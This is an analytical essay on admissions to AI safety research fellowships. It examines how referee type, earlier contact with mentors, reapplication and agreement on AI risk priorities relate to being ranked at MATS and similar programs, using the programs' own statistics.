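Bramoullé and Huremović reanalysed the Spanish exams with a method that needs no data on later performance. Suppose a committee knows things about connected candidates that don't appear on their CVs. Some of this knowledge is favourable and some is unfavourable, so connected candidates' results follow their CVs less closely than other candidates' results do. The size of that difference measures the information. A favour lowers the bar for every connected candidate, so the researchers can measure it by comparing the bars that the two groups face. In a 2018 version of the paper, they assumed that the committee discounts its private knowledge by the same formula as the program in Marta's example.

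For candidates to associate professor in Spain, a connection raised the chance of promotion from about 9% to nearly 17%. Slightly more than three fifths of the increase came from favours and about two fifths from information. For candidates to full professor, a connection raised the chance by about five percentage points, all of it from favours. Bramoullé and Huremović suggest that candidates at that stage have such long records that a committee can learn little more from an acquaintance.

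The Spanish split depends on an assumption about how committees' knowledge was distributed. When the researchers relaxed the assumption, their estimates for Spain became too unstable to use, because very few candidates there had close to an even chance of passing. In Italy, where a similar exam passed 37% of candidates, both versions of the method indicated that committees favoured connected candidates at both levels, but had useful private information only about candidates for associate professor. Favours accounted for more of the connected candidates' advantage in the less restrictive version.

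The Italian results also confirm that information helps some people and hurts others. For candidates to associate professor with less than an even chance of passing, information raised that chance by 1.4 to 2.2 percentage points, depending on the version, while for those with a better than even chance it lowered it by 1.4 to 1.9 points. Someone who already looks likely to pass has more to lose from bad news than to gain from good news. Nearly everyone who applies to a safety program has less than an even chance of getting in, so a mentor's private knowledge will tend to help the applicants she knows something about.

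Fellowship applicants most resemble the candidates for associate professor. Their records are short, often shorter than the Spanish academics', so someone who has worked with them can add a good deal of information. Unlike the Spanish evaluators, a mentor will have to supervise the person she picks, which gives her a reason to choose carefully. But a mentor who runs a stream alone can rank applicants as she likes, whereas an adviser on a Spanish committee had only one of seven votes.

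## What programs ask of referees, and what the MATS data show

How much a reference can help depends partly on when a program looks at it. Applicants for GovAI's winter 2027 fellowship in London first submit a written application, and those who advance take a 20-minute abstract reasoning test and then a paid work test. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* places reference checks in the third and final round, along with the interview, and its *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* gives the same order for Washington. Marta would therefore have shown GovAI how she reasons and writes before anyone asked about her. A bad reference could still lose her the place, but having a referee GovAI didn't know couldn't keep her from taking the tests.

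In summer 2026, MATS collected references somewhat earlier, after the language-model screen and in time for the streams' reviews. For winter 2027, MATS says that whether it contacts referees will depend on how the tracks and streams evaluate the applicant. It sends referees a form with its own questions instead of asking for a letter. That should help Marta a little, because her supervisor in Porto doesn't need to know how American professors write recommendations, and a mentor can compare his answers with other referees' answers to the same questions, though the mentor still can't tell whether he exaggerates.

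In the Anthropic Fellows Program, people spend four months on safety research with mentors from the company. Applicants submit professional references with their résumés, and a reference check comes before the technical assessments, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. Anthropic tells applicants to its January cohort that they don't need a PhD, machine-learning experience or published papers, and it states no preference about referees. OpenAI (2026) required "reference contacts" for the safety fellowship it launched in September, also without saying who they should be.

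SPAR (Supervised Program for Alignment Research), an online program of mentored projects, seems not to require references. SPAR's *Advice for applying* covers résumés, project questions and writing samples but not referees, and says that mentors, not staff, choose participants. A blogger called yeedrag, who applied to seven programs and noted the rules of six more, also lists SPAR as not requiring references. Of the 13 programs on that list, five ask for references, seven don't, and one is unknown. The seven include paid, in-person programs such as PIBBSS and London AI Safety Research Labs, so a program can evidently fill its places without asking for references.

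A SPAR mentor who has supervised someone's project can also vouch for them later, and MATS suggests SPAR to applicants who need research experience. In autumn 2025, SPAR accepted 13% of people who applied to one or two projects and 33% of those who applied to six to ten. Marta would have a much better chance of getting into SPAR than MATS, but she would have to do the project unpaid, on top of her job at the hospital.

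### Astra's preference for its own network

Astra is the only one of these fellowships that openly asks for a referee from its own network. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* requires at least two references and encourages applicants to include one from the Constellation network "when possible". Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance Stream* has the same rule. In the empirical stream, Constellation checks referees in the second of four stages, alongside the coding test and before the work tests and interview.

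Constellation also says that Astra applicants don't need prior AI safety experience, and that many of its most impactful fellows came from adjacent fields. This is compatible with asking for a referee from its network, which is large, since experts make more than 300 visits to the centre each week. A physicist, for example, may have a former labmate who now works at Constellation. But newcomers are the least likely to have such a referee. The preference for a network referee is easier to understand in the strategy and governance stream, because people who already know the risks from AI well have often met others who work on them.

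Applicants can get in without a network referee. Yeedrag won a place in Astra's empirical stream with references from a manager at an insurance company, where yeedrag had been a summer intern, and a professor who had supervised a project unrelated to safety. ERA also made an offer, but MATS didn't. However, the internship involved red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Yeedrag also wrote of wanting to "return to Constellation", so people there may already have known the applicant. Constellation doesn't appear to have published admission rates by type of referee, which would be much better evidence than one success.

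Yeedrag reports that Astra reused the references and coding score from the MATS application. This saves referees work, but if reviewers at both programs discount an unfamiliar name, Marta doesn't get two independent chances by applying to both. Constellation also hosts OpenAI's fellows and handles questions from their applicants, and three of Astra's empirical mentors take part through OpenAI's or Anthropic's own program. A referee who is well regarded at Constellation may therefore be well regarded at several programs, although neither company says it prefers such referees.

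For the MATS Residency, a separate program for people with their own research or project plans, a referee's direct knowledge of the applicant's work matters more. MATS asks for two people who can "speak directly to the quality of your work". On its two-year staff-researcher track, referees should have supervised or evaluated that work. Marta's supervisor meets this requirement, but a famous safety researcher who once talked to her at a conference does not.

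### Referees and rankings in summer 2026

The MATS fellowship doesn't ask for a referee who works in AI safety, but applicants who had one did much better. A language model sorted the summer 2026 referees into eight types, mostly by where they worked. Streams ranked 49 of the 250 applicants (19.6%) who had at least one referee at an AI safety organization, compared with 7.2% of the other applicants.

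That comparison exaggerates the difference. MATS collected references only after its first screen, so "everyone else" includes people the screen had already removed. It also includes at least 200 people who passed the screen but had no referee on record. Together these groups make up 412 applicants, and streams ranked three of them. Without these 412, the comparison rate is 137 out of 1,541, or 8.9%. Applicants with a safety-organization referee were then ranked a little over twice as often as others, rather than nearly three times as often.

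The last column of the table applies the same correction to every type of referee. An applicant with referees of two types appears in two rows.

| Type of referee | Applicants | Ranked | Share ranked | Share ranked among all others | Share ranked among others with a referee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety organization | 250 | 49 | 19.6% | 7.2% | 8.9% |
| Government or policy organization | 147 | 18 | 12.2% | 8.3% | 10.2% |
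| Unknown | 76 | 9 | 11.8% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Academia, AI and machine learning | 772 | 87 | 11.3% | 7.1% | 9.7% |
| Academia, social science, humanities or policy | 223 | 23 | 10.3% | 8.4% | 10.4% |
| AI and machine-learning industry | 324 | 33 | 10.2% | 8.3% | 10.4% |
| Academia, other science and engineering | 444 | 43 | 9.7% | 8.3% | 10.6% |
| Other industry | 296 | 13 | 4.4% | 9.2% | 11.6% |

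In the original comparison with all other applicants, "other industry" is the only referee type with a lower rate. Applicants with a government or policy referee had a higher rate than the rest. According to the commentary in the MATS analysis, their rate was lower, possibly in part because they choose tracks where fewer people reach the rankings. Those tracks do have lower rates (by MATS's count, streams ranked 6.7% of the people who chose policy and strategy, against 8.7% of those who chose empirical work), but applicants with these referees had no shortfall for this to explain.

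After the correction, six of the eight referee types are within about two percentage points of the comparison group, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Academic referees in machine learning lose most of their apparent advantage. Only referees from safety organizations and other industry still differ clearly from the comparison group.

Most successful applicants, 140 of the 189 whom streams ranked (74%), had no referee at a safety organization. Only 11% of all applicants had such a referee, so they were a minority of those ranked despite succeeding at a much higher rate. But some of the 140 probably had an in-network referee of another type. A professor who mentors for MATS would presumably count as an academic, and the categories don't record whether a mentor knew the referee.

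Marta's supervisor would probably count as "other industry", where the rate was 4.4%. People with such referees have often done less research, which lowers their composite scores, so this rate needn't mean that streams distrusted managers at hospitals and banks.

Experience could also explain much of the advantage of having a referee from a safety organization. Applicants usually get such a referee by working with them, and the composite rewards direct experience of safety research. A stream might rank these applicants more often even without reading their references. The MATS analysis describes the category as an easily obtained indicator of whether someone is "in the field". It seems to indicate more than participation in safety activities, since MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* found that the number of kinds of activity an applicant listed barely predicted ranking.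 Some applicants with such referees may also have had other advantages, such as having applied before.

### What happened in the last stage

The streams could read the references in the last stage, so any direct effect should appear there. Among the 791 empirical applicants who reached it, having a safety-organization referee predicted ranking with an AUC of 0.568, where chance would give 0.5. The uncertainty range was 0.533 to 0.607, so the relation is probably real, but the prediction looks barely better than chance.

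The AUC understates how much such a referee could matter to the few people who have one. A yes-or-no fact can't separate two applicants who both have a safety-organization referee, or two who both lack one, and each of these ties counts as half. The AUC then depends only on how common such referees are in the two groups:

AUC = 0.5 + (share of ranked applicants with one − share of unranked applicants with one)/2

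An AUC of 0.568 means that the share of applicants with a safety-organization referee was 13.6 percentage points higher among ranked applicants than among unranked ones. If the share was 12% among unranked applicants, for example, it was about 26% among ranked ones. Streams ranked 147 of the 791 applicants, so in this example they would have ranked about 33% of those with such a referee and 16% of those without.

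Among everyone in the summer 2026 pool with any referee on record, the same formula gives an AUC of 0.57 for having a safety-organization referee. That AUC hardly changed in the last stage, while the composite's fell sharply. The comparison is rough, because the pool includes all tracks and the last-stage figure covers only the empirical track. Still, it suggests that the advantage didn't come mainly from early screening, since streams preferred applicants with these referees even among people who had passed it.

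The MATS analysis also used a logistic regression to estimate an applicant's chance of ranking from several facts at once. Among the referee types, a safety-organization referee was the strongest predictor. The reference variables together reached an AUC of 0.629, compared with MATS's figure of 0.678 for the composite score. According to the commentary, references add only modestly to what other features capture.

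The regression can't support that conclusion, because it includes only the types and number of referees. No model included both referee types and skill scores. A simpler check would be to compare applicants with equal scores. Suppose streams ranked 30% of applicants with a composite score of about 2.5 and a safety-organization referee, but only 15% of those with the same score and no such referee. Measured skill couldn't explain that gap. The gap could come from what the referees wrote, from favours, or from abilities that the composite misses.

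MATS's overview recommends drawing reviewers' attention to referees who work at safety organizations. But each stream's reviewers can already read the references, and the type of organization a referee works at adds no information about the quality of an applicant's work. Highlighting it could lead a busy mentor to give more weight to where a referee works than to what the referee wrote.

### How the fellows did

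If streams prefer applicants with safety-organization referees for good reasons, those applicants should do well as fellows. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* examines this for the cohort before summer 2026, the only one with data on both referee types and mentors' ratings. It covers 86 fellows. Mentors gave the 32 with a safety-organization referee an average of 7.65 out of 10, and the other 54 an average of 7.31.

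Ratings varied much more than this within the cohort. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* shows that the middle half of them ran from 6.75 to 8.25. If they roughly followed a bell curve, their standard deviation was about 1.1, and the standard error of the gap between the two groups was:

1.1 × √(1/32 + 1/54) ≈ 0.25

The true difference could therefore plausibly be anything from a disadvantage of about 0.15 points to an advantage of about 0.8.

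The results for the other referee types are another reason not to read much into these averages. The nine fellows with academic referees from other sciences and engineering had the largest advantage, averaging 7.90 against 7.38 for everyone else. The 40 fellows with academic referees in machine learning averaged 7.18, against 7.67 for the others. With so many small groups, one or two sizeable gaps are likely to arise by chance, so these figures are weak evidence that MATS should prefer recommendations from academics in other fields to those from machine-learning academics.

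The MATS analysis then tested whether knowing that a fellow had a referee from a safety organization helped predict mentors' ratings beyond the central review scores, which covered research independence, publications, technical execution and motivation to work on AI safety. For the 59 fellows with the necessary data, the review scores alone accounted for 18.3% of the variation in mentors' ratings, and adding the referee category did not change that figure.

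According to the commentary, the review had already captured most of the information in the category. That may be right, but the analysis doesn't report the 59 fellows' averages separately, so they may have shown no gap at all. A true difference of half a point in either direction could easily go undetected in a group this small. If the reviewers read the references before scoring, their scores would already include some of what the references contributed.

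Other information from applications doesn't predict the ratings very well either. In MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, all the features together accounted for 8% to 34% of the variation, depending on the cohort. Much of a rating depends on things nobody knows at selection, such as how well a project works out. So the result for 59 fellows is little reason to think references useless, especially as the analysis covered only where the referees worked, not what they wrote. A careful account of how someone handled a failed experiment might predict much more.

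### The outcome test

An outcome test for favouritism compares the insiders and outsiders a program only just admitted. Those insiders should do worse than those outsiders if insiders face a lower bar, and about equally well if everyone faces the same bar. Comparing the averages of all admitted insiders and outsiders is a poor way to detect favouritism, because the averages also depend on how strong the best people in each group are.

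Suppose we knew what rating each applicant would earn as a fellow. A program admits three outsiders, who would earn 7.0, 7.2 and 7.7, and three insiders, who would earn 6.5, 7.6 and 8.8. The insiders average 7.6 and the outsiders 7.3, a gap close to the one at MATS, but the insiders' average is higher only because one of them would earn 8.8. The program has still admitted an insider at 6.5, and it may have rejected outsiders at 6.9.

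It is also easy to mistake a lower average score among admitted insiders for evidence of favouritism. A program that sets the same bar of 7.0 for everyone might admit insiders who scored 7.0, 7.1 and 7.2, and outsiders who scored 7.0, 7.5 and 8.0. The insiders would average 7.1 and the outsiders 7.5.

An outcome test also keeps us from mistaking better information for favouritism, because in a program that shows no favouritism, applicants right at its admission threshold have the same expected ability whoever vouched for them.

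The MATS averages can't serve as an outcome test because they combine fellows who nearly missed a place with fellows any stream would have taken. The analysis doesn't identify which fellows were marginal. At most, the averages are weak evidence against large-scale favouritism.

The ratings are also a doubtful measure for this purpose. Each is the average of four marks, for domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and mission alignment. Someone who has worked with a safety organization will probably know more about AI safety than a newcomer who does equally good research. If the 32 fellows scored 0.67 points higher on safety knowledge and on mission alignment, and no higher on the other two, their average would be 0.33 points higher, which would account for the whole gap.

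Comparing the four marks separately might not solve the problem. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single factor accounted for 69% of the variation in this cohort's marks. It interprets this as a halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises every mark, but fellows who are good at one thing may also be good at the others, which would look the same in the data. If there is a halo effect, a mentor impressed by a fellow's knowledge of the field may overrate her research too.

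Mentors had also usually helped choose the fellows they rated. A mentor who admitted a friend's student as a favour might also rate that student generously. Publications would be a more independent measure, but they take time, and only 14% of this cohort had published anything when MATS counted about six months after the program.

MATS could run a better test on the summer 2026 cohort, because it has the streams' preference lists as well as the referee types. Among the lowest-ranked fellows who got in, it could compare those who had a safety-organization referee with those who didn't. The comparison should be within streams where possible, since a popular mentor's last choice may be stronger than another mentor's first.

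One cohort would still be too small. If a fifth of the 126 people with offers counted as marginal, there would be about 25 marginal fellows, perhaps six or seven of them with a referee from a safety organization. If ratings were as spread out as in the previous cohort, the ratings of fellows with and without such a referee would have to differ by about a full point before chance became an unlikely explanation. Pooling four such cohorts would reduce that to about half a point, which is still more than the gap MATS found.

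## Applicants the program already knows

A mentor relies on a referee when she hasn't seen the applicant's work herself. Sometimes she already knows him because she trained him, set him a work test in an earlier round, or met him while he was at another program in the same building. These kinds of prior contact give her very different evidence. She learns something about his ability if he does well on a test open to everyone, but she may learn only that she likes him if they just shared lunches.

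### Neel Nanda's trainees

Neel Nanda mentors for MATS and leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models. Applicants for summer 2026 included 23 people he had trained. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that 14 of them failed the central review, but streams still ranked eight of those 14. Streams ranked none of the 892 other empirical applicants whom the review rejected.

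This contrast is partly an artefact of how MATS drew the groups. The 892 are, by definition, the people who had no special route to the last stage, so they had almost no chance of being ranked (though streams did take up 11 of them for a test or something similar). A fairer comparison is between the trainees and people the streams could consider. Streams ranked 13 of Nanda's 23 trainees, or 57%, against 19% of all empirical applicants at the last stage. They ranked 11% of the 118 people who advanced because the language model had recommended them to other streams. Because there were so few trainees, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 74%, but even 37% is almost twice the rate for all empirical applicants at that stage.

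Nanda runs his own selection alongside MATS's. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) set an earlier deadline for his stream than for the others. About 32 people would train online for five weeks in February and March, and about eight of them would go on to the full program in June. The MATS analysis doesn't give dates for the 23 people's training, but many of them probably came from this group.

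In *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, Nanda asked applicants for the previous round to spend 12 to 20 hours on an interpretability problem of their choice and write up what they learned. Those he picked for training had three part-time weeks to prepare, then two full-time weeks for a research sprint in pairs. He chose his fellows based largely on their work in the sprint. He wrote that he wanted the most promising people rather than those with the best credentials, and five of his eight fellows in summer 2025 had minimal experience in the field. He has used roughly this process since at least the winter of 2023–24, when, according to MATS, his trainees' month-long remote course ended in a sprint that informed his decisions.

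Nanda's tie to his trainees begins with a test open to strangers. That tie gives no trainee an advantage over the others in his stream, because everyone he considers for a summer place has done the same training. The advisers on Spanish promotion committees, by contrast, judged their own students against people they had never taught. Nanda may still come to like some trainees more than others, and it is hard to tell who did what in a sprint done in pairs. He calls his assessment of applicants "super noisy".

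A mentor who has watched someone do research can reasonably overrule a central score. Suppose, in the earlier calculation with its bar of 1.5, that the score measures ability with an error of 1 and the sprint with an error of 0.5. One trainee has an average score of 0 and a sprint result of 2.5. His estimated ability is 0 on the score alone, but with the sprint it is (4 × 2.5 + 0)/6, or 1.67, and he gets in. Another trainee with the same score and a sprint result of 2 has an estimate of 1.33, which is below the bar, but a mentor who likes him and adds 0.2 would let him in too. The two would look the same in admissions data, each with a low central score and a place on a preference list.

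Among the trainees, the central score seems to have made no difference to who was ranked. Streams ranked five of the nine who passed the central review and eight of the 14 who failed, almost the same proportion. Whoever ranked them evidently relied on something the score didn't capture, which could have been the quality of their research or a personal tie.

MATS concludes that the composite score "correctly identified" the 14 rejected applicants as below the bar. This is circular, because the bar is a cut-off on that same score. The 14 averaged 2.12, compared with 1.78 for the other rejected applicants and 2.46 for everyone at the last stage. MATS gives the cut-off as 0.00, which must be an error, so it isn't clear how narrowly the 14 missed it.

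It would help to know which mentors ranked the 13. Nanda had room for about eight fellows, so some of them were probably on a waitlist or on other mentors' lists. In summer 2025, five people who did his training but didn't join his stream found other MATS mentors through it. If those mentors had read the trainees' sprint projects, the training had let the trainees show what they could do, but if the mentors relied mainly on Nanda's word, he was acting as an in-network referee. MATS counted a ranking by any stream and didn't compare the results with Nanda's own list, so its figures can't show which of these happened.

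### People who apply again

In summer 2026, people who had applied to MATS before did much better than first-time applicants. The table gives the figures from MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Returning | First-time |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 567 | 1,633 |
| Share ranked | 15.2% (12.5–18.4%) | 6.2% (5.2–7.5%) |
| Average composite score | 1.93 | 1.51 |
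| Empirical applicants at the last stage | 278 | 513 |
| Share ranked | 25.9% (21.1–31.4%) | 14.6% (11.8–17.9%) |
| Average composite score | 2.51 | 2.44 |

The difference between the two groups' rates is larger at the last stage (11 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 5 to 17) than in the whole pool (nine points), and the two intervals for the last stage are well apart. Only the ratio between the rates shrinks, from 2.4 to 1.8. The table therefore doesn't support the commentary's claim that the gap "narrows substantially" at the last stage and that streams don't see the two groups very differently there.

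The commentary also attributes most of the advantage to the earlier stages. But 49% of returning applicants reached the last stage on the empirical track, compared with 31% of first-timers, a ratio of about 1.6. Once there, returning applicants had 1.8 times the first-timers' rate of ranking. The streams' own choices therefore seem to have mattered at least as much as the screening before them. (The 1.6 is rough, because the totals include people who applied only to other tracks.)

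The composite score can't explain much of what happened at the last stage, because the two groups' averages differ by 0.07. That is about half of what one more point for soft skills would add to Marta's score.

Returning applicants to MATS do no worse than newcomers. They might do slightly worse if everyone MATS turned down applied again unchanged, because the strongest people from earlier rounds had already got in. But people who came close last time may be more likely to try again, while those who were far off give up. Others will have learned how to fill in the form or become better researchers in the meantime. Some mentors may also recognize a name, because they remember a good work test or have since become friends with the applicant.

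Better form-filling and better research skills should both raise the composite score, so they explain the early stages more easily than the last one. They could still matter in the last stage, because streams have their own questions and a returning applicant may choose her streams more wisely.

*My experience applying to MATS 6.0* illustrates how hard these explanations are to separate. The applicant had been rejected in earlier rounds and wondered whether applying to more mentors would have helped, but decided that the real problem had been a lack of exciting safety research. In 2024 five mentors made offers, and the work that had interested mentors most was a benchmark for making models forget dangerous knowledge and a project at METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do on their own. The applicant had clearly grown as a researcher, but had done so inside the field, where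 people tend to gain skills and acquaintances at the same time.

"Returning" applicants also include people with much closer ties to MATS than a past rejection. MATS asked only whether someone had applied before, so a former fellow would have to answer yes. A commenter on *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, a LessWrong post, reported that an average of 10% of each MATS cohort had done the program before. Some of Nanda's trainees may also have answered yes.

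At the extreme, the 72 returning applicants whom streams ranked at the last stage would include 12 former fellows and all 13 of Nanda's successful trainees, with no overlap between the two groups. Without those 25 people, the rate would be 47 out of 253, or 18.6%, and chance could explain the remaining difference from first-timers. The 72 probably included fewer of these people. Still, a couple of dozen people whom mentors had already supervised could account for much of the advantage that returning applicants seem to have as a group.

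MATS recommends recording which round returning applicants previously applied in and whether a stream ranked them in that round. Recording which streams considered them would also be useful. If returning applicants do better because mentors remember them, their advantage should be concentrated in those streams, whereas if they have become better researchers, they should also do well with mentors who don't know them.

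MATS and SPAR both encourage people to reapply. MATS tells applicants that an earlier application doesn't count against them and that it "routinely" accepts people who have applied many times. SPAR points out that mentors decide differently and that the difference between accepted and rejected applicants can be small. If decisions are partly luck, applying more than once improves the chance of getting in. Someone with a 6% chance in each round has about a 17% chance over three. But luck alone wouldn't change their odds in any one round, so it can't explain why returning applicants did better than newcomers in the same round.

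### Moving between programs

Applicants who are new to one program can also be well known at another. *Where do AI safety fellows go?* covers the LinkedIn profiles of 647 current and former fellows of nine programs, including MATS, GovAI, ERA and PIBBSS. Of these fellows, 80 (12.4%) had done another fellowship first and 72 (11.1%) did one afterwards. Altogether, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship.

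People who do more than one fellowship tend to do MATS late. Of its 218 fellows in the data, 33 (15.1%) had done another fellowship before and 15 (6.9%) did one later. ERA tends to come earlier, with 9.5% of its fellows having done another fellowship before and 20.2% doing one after, and the compiler calls it a feeder for other fellowships. Fellows moved most often between MATS and SPAR and between GovAI and ERA, with 13 moves for each pair, counting both directions. There were nine moves between MATS and AI Safety Camp, an online research program, and seven between MATS and ARENA. GovAI shared nine moves with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and seven with Talos Network, which also works on AI governance.

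The compiler was surprised that so few people had done a fellowship before and inferred that programs mostly take people from outside the usual fellowship route. That may be true of fellowships in the narrow sense, but it doesn't show that most fellows arrived without ties, because the data leave out introductory courses, student groups and friendships. The people whom course mentors recommended to SERI in 2021 would count as newcomers in these data if they had taken only the course.

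Even the count of earlier fellowships is probably too low. The compiler acknowledges that people are less likely to list a small online program on LinkedIn once they have been to MATS. If only half of those who had done another fellowship before MATS listed it, the true share would be about 30% instead of 15%. But the compiler also estimates that the data cover only a third to a half of all alumni, and a commenter suggested that many of the missing alumni had left the field and dropped the fellowship from their profiles. Those people may have had fewer ties to begin with.

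ARENA's figures come from its own participants, so they don't depend on what people put on LinkedIn. Of the 26 people who completed its summer 2026 bootcamp, ARENA classed eight (31%) as coming from AI safety work or fellowships. People often attend the bootcamp before a research fellowship, so even a program that is an early step into AI safety draws heavily on people already in the field.

The LinkedIn data also can't show how much an earlier fellowship helps, because they don't include rejected applicants. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 60 places, and 50 of them have done a fellowship before. If nine of those 50 get in, they make up 15% of the fellows, the same share as at MATS. But their acceptance rate is 18%, compared with about 5% for everyone else. So a program can strongly prefer applicants who have done a fellowship before, even if most of its fellows haven't.

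Many people treat the programs as a series of steps, each preparing them for the next. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* recommends starting with BlueDot's courses on the basics of AI safety, then learning to code with ARENA's material, doing unpaid online projects with a program such as SPAR, and finally applying to full-time fellowships such as MATS. By this account, a line on a résumé helps at each step, but a paper or other finished research helps much more. The roadmap also estimates, from anecdotes, that the typical person who gets a full-time fellowship already has a first-author paper at a leading machine-learning conference or something comparable.

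If the paper is what counts, the earlier program mostly gave the applicant a chance to produce evidence that anyone can read. Admission to a program can also be evidence. ARENA had about 570 applications for summer 2026 and required a coding test and interviews before admitting anyone, so a mentor who sees ARENA on an application knows that the applicant passed them.

But these programs also introduce people to one another. ARENA runs in the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared office where LASR Labs, PIBBSS and Pivotal also run programs, according to ARENA's call for applicants. During the final week of the summer 2026 bootcamp, a MATS staff member gave a careers talk and took questions. Participants often said they learned most about the wider field over shared meals, and two of the hiring processes they were in by the end came directly from their being in the building. Someone who learned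 the same material alone from ARENA's website might be just as good an engineer but would not have met these people.

In MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, the number of safety activities barely predicted an applicant's ranking, but this count gives a weekend course the same weight as months of supervised research. Years of involvement predicted ranking slightly better, with an AUC of 0.597 among all applicants and 0.573 among empirical applicants at the last stage. The names of the programs would be more informative, but the application form mistakenly swapped the questions about research programs and courses, which made many of those answers unreliable. So the weak result for the count doesn't rule out an advantage from an earlier program, such as having a SPAR mentor who also works with MATS.

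### Getting in without contacts

Some people do get in with few visible ties. *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* is by someone who was living in South Africa and applied to every fellowship then open: Astra, CAIRF, ERA, MARS, MATS, Pivotal and SPAR. Several rejected them before MATS accepted them in mid-November. The account mentions no friend or former supervisor at MATS, but it is mostly advice to programs about their application forms, so it might have left out such a tie.

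Yeedrag, the blogger who got into Astra with two referees from outside AI safety, also applied to five SPAR projects and had half-hour interviews with two mentors, according to *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025). SPAR rejected yeedrag from all five. Both mentors had expected yeedrag to get in and got in touch to ask what had happened. After a conversation with SPAR's organizers, yeedrag got a place. The mentors knew yeedrag only through interviews earned with a written application, and their follow-up helped correct a mistake. An applicant whose mentors hadn't followed up might never have learned that the rejection was a mistake.

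Stories like these come mostly from people who succeeded. In the forum thread *I am unable to get any AI safety related fellowships*, one commenter reported applying without success to every advertised AI safety fellowship or scholarship for at least five years, even though politicians had cited the commenter's work in parliament twice in the previous year. The commenter's explanation was that well over a thousand people were competing for perhaps a dozen places, and that programs wanted people at a particular career stage or in a particular location. The commenter advised others to keep applying but also to look outside EA.

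## Community membership and shared views as grounds for admission

The commenter who advised others to look outside EA blamed five years of rejections on career stage and location. Another rejected applicant might suspect that programs prefer members of the EA or rationalist communities. This is hard to test, partly because members often know the arguments about AI risk, care about the outcome, and agree on which risks matter most, and a program might be selecting for those traits rather than for membership.

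People who have spent years on LessWrong often belong to the community, know the arguments for AI risk, find them convincing, want to prevent a catastrophe, and share a view of which dangers are greatest. But a person can have some of these traits without the others. A member of an EA group may work on malaria and know little about AI. An academic who teaches the arguments for AI risk may find them unconvincing. Someone who has read only two articles about AI catastrophe may badly want to prevent it. And two researchers who have spent their careers on AI safety may disagree about whether the greater danger is terrorists using AI or AI systems that escape human control.

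Programs tend to ask for several signs of community membership and shared views at once. MATS wants applicants who are "genuinely committed" to making AI safe, rather than wanting any career in AI, and who already know the main models of AI risk. It also advises them to connect with the AI alignment community to improve their chances. In EA, "value-aligned" is a common term of approval. According to *What actually is “value-alignment”?*, people who use the term typically mean commitment to a particular package of views, beyond wanting to do as much good as possible.

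No safety program appears to have published admission rates for members and non-members of either community, so the direct effect of membership is unmeasured. ERA's comparison of referral sources doesn't measure it either, because many people who read the EA Forum would not call themselves effective altruists. *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety*, written by a MATS fellow, asks programs to publish the education, previous fellowships and AI safety experience of the people they accept, but not their community membership.

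### The risk-ranking score

The closest available measure is of agreement about which AI risks should take priority. Applicants to MATS for summer 2026 ranked a set of risks by priority, and the program scored each ranking from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference ranking. MATS then divided the 2,199 applicants with scores into fifths.

| Applicants by risk-ranking score | Average score | Taken up by a stream | Ranked by a stream |
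|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 40.5 | 15.8% | 3.8% |
| Second fifth | 57.9 | 18.5% | 5.3% |
| Middle fifth | 69.7 | 26.1% | 8.4% |
| Fourth fifth | 81.2 | 26.9% | 10.5% |
| Highest fifth | 94.8 | 30.7% | 15.1% |

Streams ranked people in the highest fifth four times as often as people in the lowest, and the AUC over the whole pool was 0.646. The relation is reliable but weak, since streams left 85% of the highest fifth unranked and ranked about 17 people from the lowest.

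According to the commentary in the MATS analysis, most of the effect came from the earlier stages, and the score added little once streams were choosing. The figures don't support this very well. Among the 791 empirical applicants at the last stage, the AUC was still 0.612, a much smaller drop than the composite score's fall from 0.82 to 0.68. The table also suggests that the score still mattered once streams were choosing. High scorers were about twice as likely as low scorers to be taken up by a stream for a test or interview. If streams ranked only people they had taken up, they ranked 49% of those from the highest-scoring fifth and 24% of those from the lowest.

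It is unclear from the analysis whether streams could see the score, so they may have made these decisions without it. A mentor might have noticed the same outlook in an applicant's essay, or preferred research experience that high scorers happened to have. MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* tested whether the score helped to predict ranking once the composite was known. Adding the score raised the AUC from 0.678 to 0.705, a larger gain than the coding test gave, but the uncertainty range for the gain runs from slightly below zero to 0.062. The result therefore doesn't establish whether agreement on risks helped applicants beyond their measured skills.

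The number of kinds of AI safety activity an applicant listed had an AUC of only 0.525 in the whole pool and 0.518 at the last stage, and MATS found that it added nothing to the composite. If streams had been rewarding applicants merely for being involved in the field, this count should have had a higher AUC. The result is only weak evidence about community membership, because the form asked about work and study in AI safety, and someone can do much of this without joining EA or reading LessWrong.

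### What a high score might mean

The MATS analysis doesn't give the list of risks, the reference ordering or the scoring formula, so this example uses invented ones. Suppose the reference ranks five risks in this order: AI systems that escape human control, AI-assisted bioweapons, large cyberattacks, extreme concentration of power, and unfair automated decisions. The score is the percentage of the ten possible pairs of risks that an applicant puts in the same order as the reference.

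A colleague of Marta's at the hospital also applies. He has seen software give worse advice about some patients than about others, so he moves unfair decisions from last place to first and keeps the others in the same order. That puts four of the ten pairs the wrong way round, so he scores 60. He may never have come across the argument that people could lose control of AI. Or he may know it well but find it less convincing than what he has seen at work, or care more about today's patients than about people who might live in a century. He scores 60 whichever is true, although a mentor would presumably want to treat these cases differently.

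His answer would not be unusual among researchers. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety, ethics or governance and asked them to rate four possible harms. They rated the risks of biased decisions and human extinction above the other two, and thought biased decisions were more imminent. An applicant can therefore know the subject and still disagree with ranking extinction first.

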